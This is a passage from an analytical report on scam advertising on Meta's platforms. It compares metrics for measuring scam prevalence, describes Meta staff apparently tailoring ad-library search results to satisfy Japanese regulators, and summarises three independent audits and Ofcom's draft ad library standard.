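| Prevalence by views | How often users see scams | Gen's researchers, for English-language advertisements on Meta |
| Time to removal | How long scams stay up | Meta, for links that Taiwan's authorities report |
| Money taken before a ban | What the platform earned from advertisers it later banned | Reuters, from leaked Meta documents covering some accounts |
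| Repeat offenders | How often known fraudsters return | The FCA, for two kinds of product on Meta |
| Reported losses by platform | What victims say they lost | The FTC, for the United States |

Time to removal can be misleading, because an advertisement with a large budget may reach more people in two hours than one with a small budget reaches in a week. The number of views before removal would be more informative, and platforms already record it.

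The most direct test of verification would be the amount a platform collects from an advertiser before banning it, which is S in the earlier break-even calculation. The platform's billing system records this amount for every banned advertiser. If the typical amount fell from $2,000 to $50, many fraudsters would no longer make a profit, regardless of how the number of removals changed.

Gen's data shows why a measure of repeat offenders should count views as well as advertisements. According to Corrons and colleagues, ten advertisers were behind 56% of the scam advertisements, and their scam advertisements received 57.9 million views. That is 19% of scam views in the EU and UK together, or 40% of those in the EU if the figure covers only the EU. Banning the ten advertisers would therefore have removed most of the scam advertisements but probably less than half of the scam views.

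Reported losses come closest to measuring harm. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion to social media scams in 2025, including $794 million on Facebook, according to FTC figures cited by AI CERTs, a certification company. They reported losing another $659 million on WhatsApp and Instagram, according to BrokerChooser (2026), a site that compares brokers. These three Meta services accounted for about 69% of the total. The losses include scams that began with messages and unpaid posts. Meta also has more users than most of its rivals, so a fair comparison would adjust for how much people use each service.

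### How Meta passed Japan's test

In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching Meta's ad library for scams, and Meta's staff realised that the regulators were using the results as a "simple test" of the company's work. Meta feared that Japan would soon make it verify every advertiser, so its staff repeated the public's searches and deleted the scams they found. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management, the staff were trying to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams.

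Takayuki Kobayashi, a legislator from Japan's ruling party, told local media that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not make verification compulsory. The responsible ministry declined to comment to Reuters, so people outside the government don't know how much the cleaner search results influenced that decision.

Meta then used the method in other countries, including the United States, India, Australia and Brazil. Staff compiled a list of keywords for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". They also made the library show only active advertisements by default, and had Meta's systems recheck every advertisement that appeared in a new search. Managers considered removing keyword search but kept it because they were wary of how regulators would react.

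Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that there was nothing misleading about deleting scams everywhere, and that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, who investigated fraud at Meta until 2023, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Deleting a scam everywhere protects people, as Stone says, but search results can improve much faster than the platform as a whole. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and regulators' usual searches would find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, those searches will find nothing, although 90% of the scams are still running.

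Regulators can make this harder by changing their search terms without warning and by taking random samples instead of relying on keywords. They should also save the first results of every search. If a search prompts Meta to recheck the advertisements it returns, a second search may find fewer scams only because someone ran the first.

### What independent audits found

Three audits published in 2025 and 2026 used ad libraries to look for scams, each with a different way of choosing advertisements.

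*Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025), commissioned by Austria's digital regulator, KommAustria, examines advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers searched Meta's ad library through its API for phrases typical of eight kinds of fraud, then removed legitimate advertisers by hand. Gen's researchers instead collected advertisements with English text and checked where their links led. Reset Tech began with 390 health products whose advertisements made unfounded medical claims, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council.

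| Audit | Period | Advertisements identified | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 634,041 fraudulent or problematic | 1.01 billion in the EU |
| Gen | 23 days, published February 2026 | 4.51 million scams out of 14.57 million | 304 million out of 10.76 billion in the EU and UK |
| Reset Tech | Launched from 2023 to 2026 | 350,549 on Facebook, 2,073 on Google | Almost 878 million on Facebook, 5.9–8.3 million on Google, in the EU |

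Of the three audits, only Gen's can estimate prevalence, because it also counted the advertisements that were not scams. Keyword searches give a minimum count, which depends heavily on the keywords. In the Austrian study, four gambling terms produced 71% of the advertisements, and without them the total would be about 185,000. Some of the advertisements were misleading but not clearly criminal.

The audience figures for Austria, and those for Facebook in the Reset Tech study, add up reach, which is Meta's estimate of how many accounts saw each advertisement. The Austrian study's total of a billion counts a person once for each different advertisement they saw, so it is not the number of people who saw the advertisements. Reach can understate the number of views, because someone who saw the same advertisement ten times is counted only once.

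By the time Auer and colleagues collected their data, Meta had removed 62.4% of the advertisements they found. Meta was therefore catching many of these scams, though often after people had seen them. Many advertisements ran for only a few days or hours, so a fraudster could finish a campaign before Meta removed it. The researchers also saw new advertisements from pages whose accounts Meta had marked as disabled. This is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the removal rate, because Meta had already identified those advertisers.

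Reset Tech found about 170 times as many of these health advertisements on Facebook as on Google. The researchers suggested that Facebook's advertisements cost less and allow more precise targeting, according to The New York Times' *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026). They also said Meta's ad library is more transparent than Google's, which made its scams easier to find, so the true gap may be smaller. A company whose library is harder to search will look better in studies like this one, which gives every platform a reason to disclose less.

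Estimates from models need even more caution. The Independent's *95 billion scam adverts shown to Britons on social media last year* reports a calculation by Juniper Research for Revolut, which has an interest in blaming platforms for its customers' losses. Spread across about 50 million British users, 95 billion views a year is about five scam advertisements per person per day. Meta's leaked figure of 15 billion a day is about four for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users. This similarity only weakly supports Juniper's estimate, because Juniper's report cites the leaked documents.

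Independent audits can still lead to action. The European Commission lists complaints from the Austrian regulator among the evidence for its December findings against Meta, but does not say whether those complaints included the regulator's study.

### What Ofcom's draft ad library standard would change

A common standard for ad libraries would make it harder for a platform to benefit from having a poor one. The FCA told Ofcom that without ad libraries it would be "almost impossible" to do significant work to find fraudulent advertisements. Under the draft, anyone could search a library without registering, and platforms would have to consult experts regularly about improvements.

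The draft standard is better suited to finding scams than to measuring them. Each entry would have to show whether the advertisement is still active, but platforms would not have to say whether they had removed it for breaking the rules. A researcher who found 1,000 inactive scam advertisements could not tell how many the platform had removed and how many had stopped running for other reasons. Requiring platforms to give the date of removal and the reason would solve this and show how long each scam ran.

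Ofcom would also accept an estimate of how many people an advertisement was meant to reach, and a platform would have to give the actual reach only if it had no such estimate. Researchers need the number of views to calculate prevalence, and an advertisement that targets a million people may reach 67 of them before its budget runs out or the platform removes it.

In the Austrian study, the field for who paid for an advertisement was free text that Meta did not verify, and fraudsters had entered random digits, brand names and even "facebook". Researchers cannot reliably count repeat offenders from such data. Advertiser verification would also improve the library, because outsiders could link advertisements from different accounts to the same person or company. Ofcom's draft calls for the name in which the account is registered, but H1 would not require proof of identity, so some of those names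 could still be false.

Ofcom would also need to check that the libraries are complete. EU law already requires platforms to keep records for a year, yet Auer and colleagues could no longer find some advertisements they had documented earlier. Under the same law, platforms must hide the content of advertisements they have removed and record the reason instead, which may explain some of the gaps. But the researchers also found that text searches missed advertisements still in the library, so they had to drop several celebrities' names from their keywords. Ofcom could test for both problems by saving a random sample of advertisements when they first appear and searching for them again a month later.
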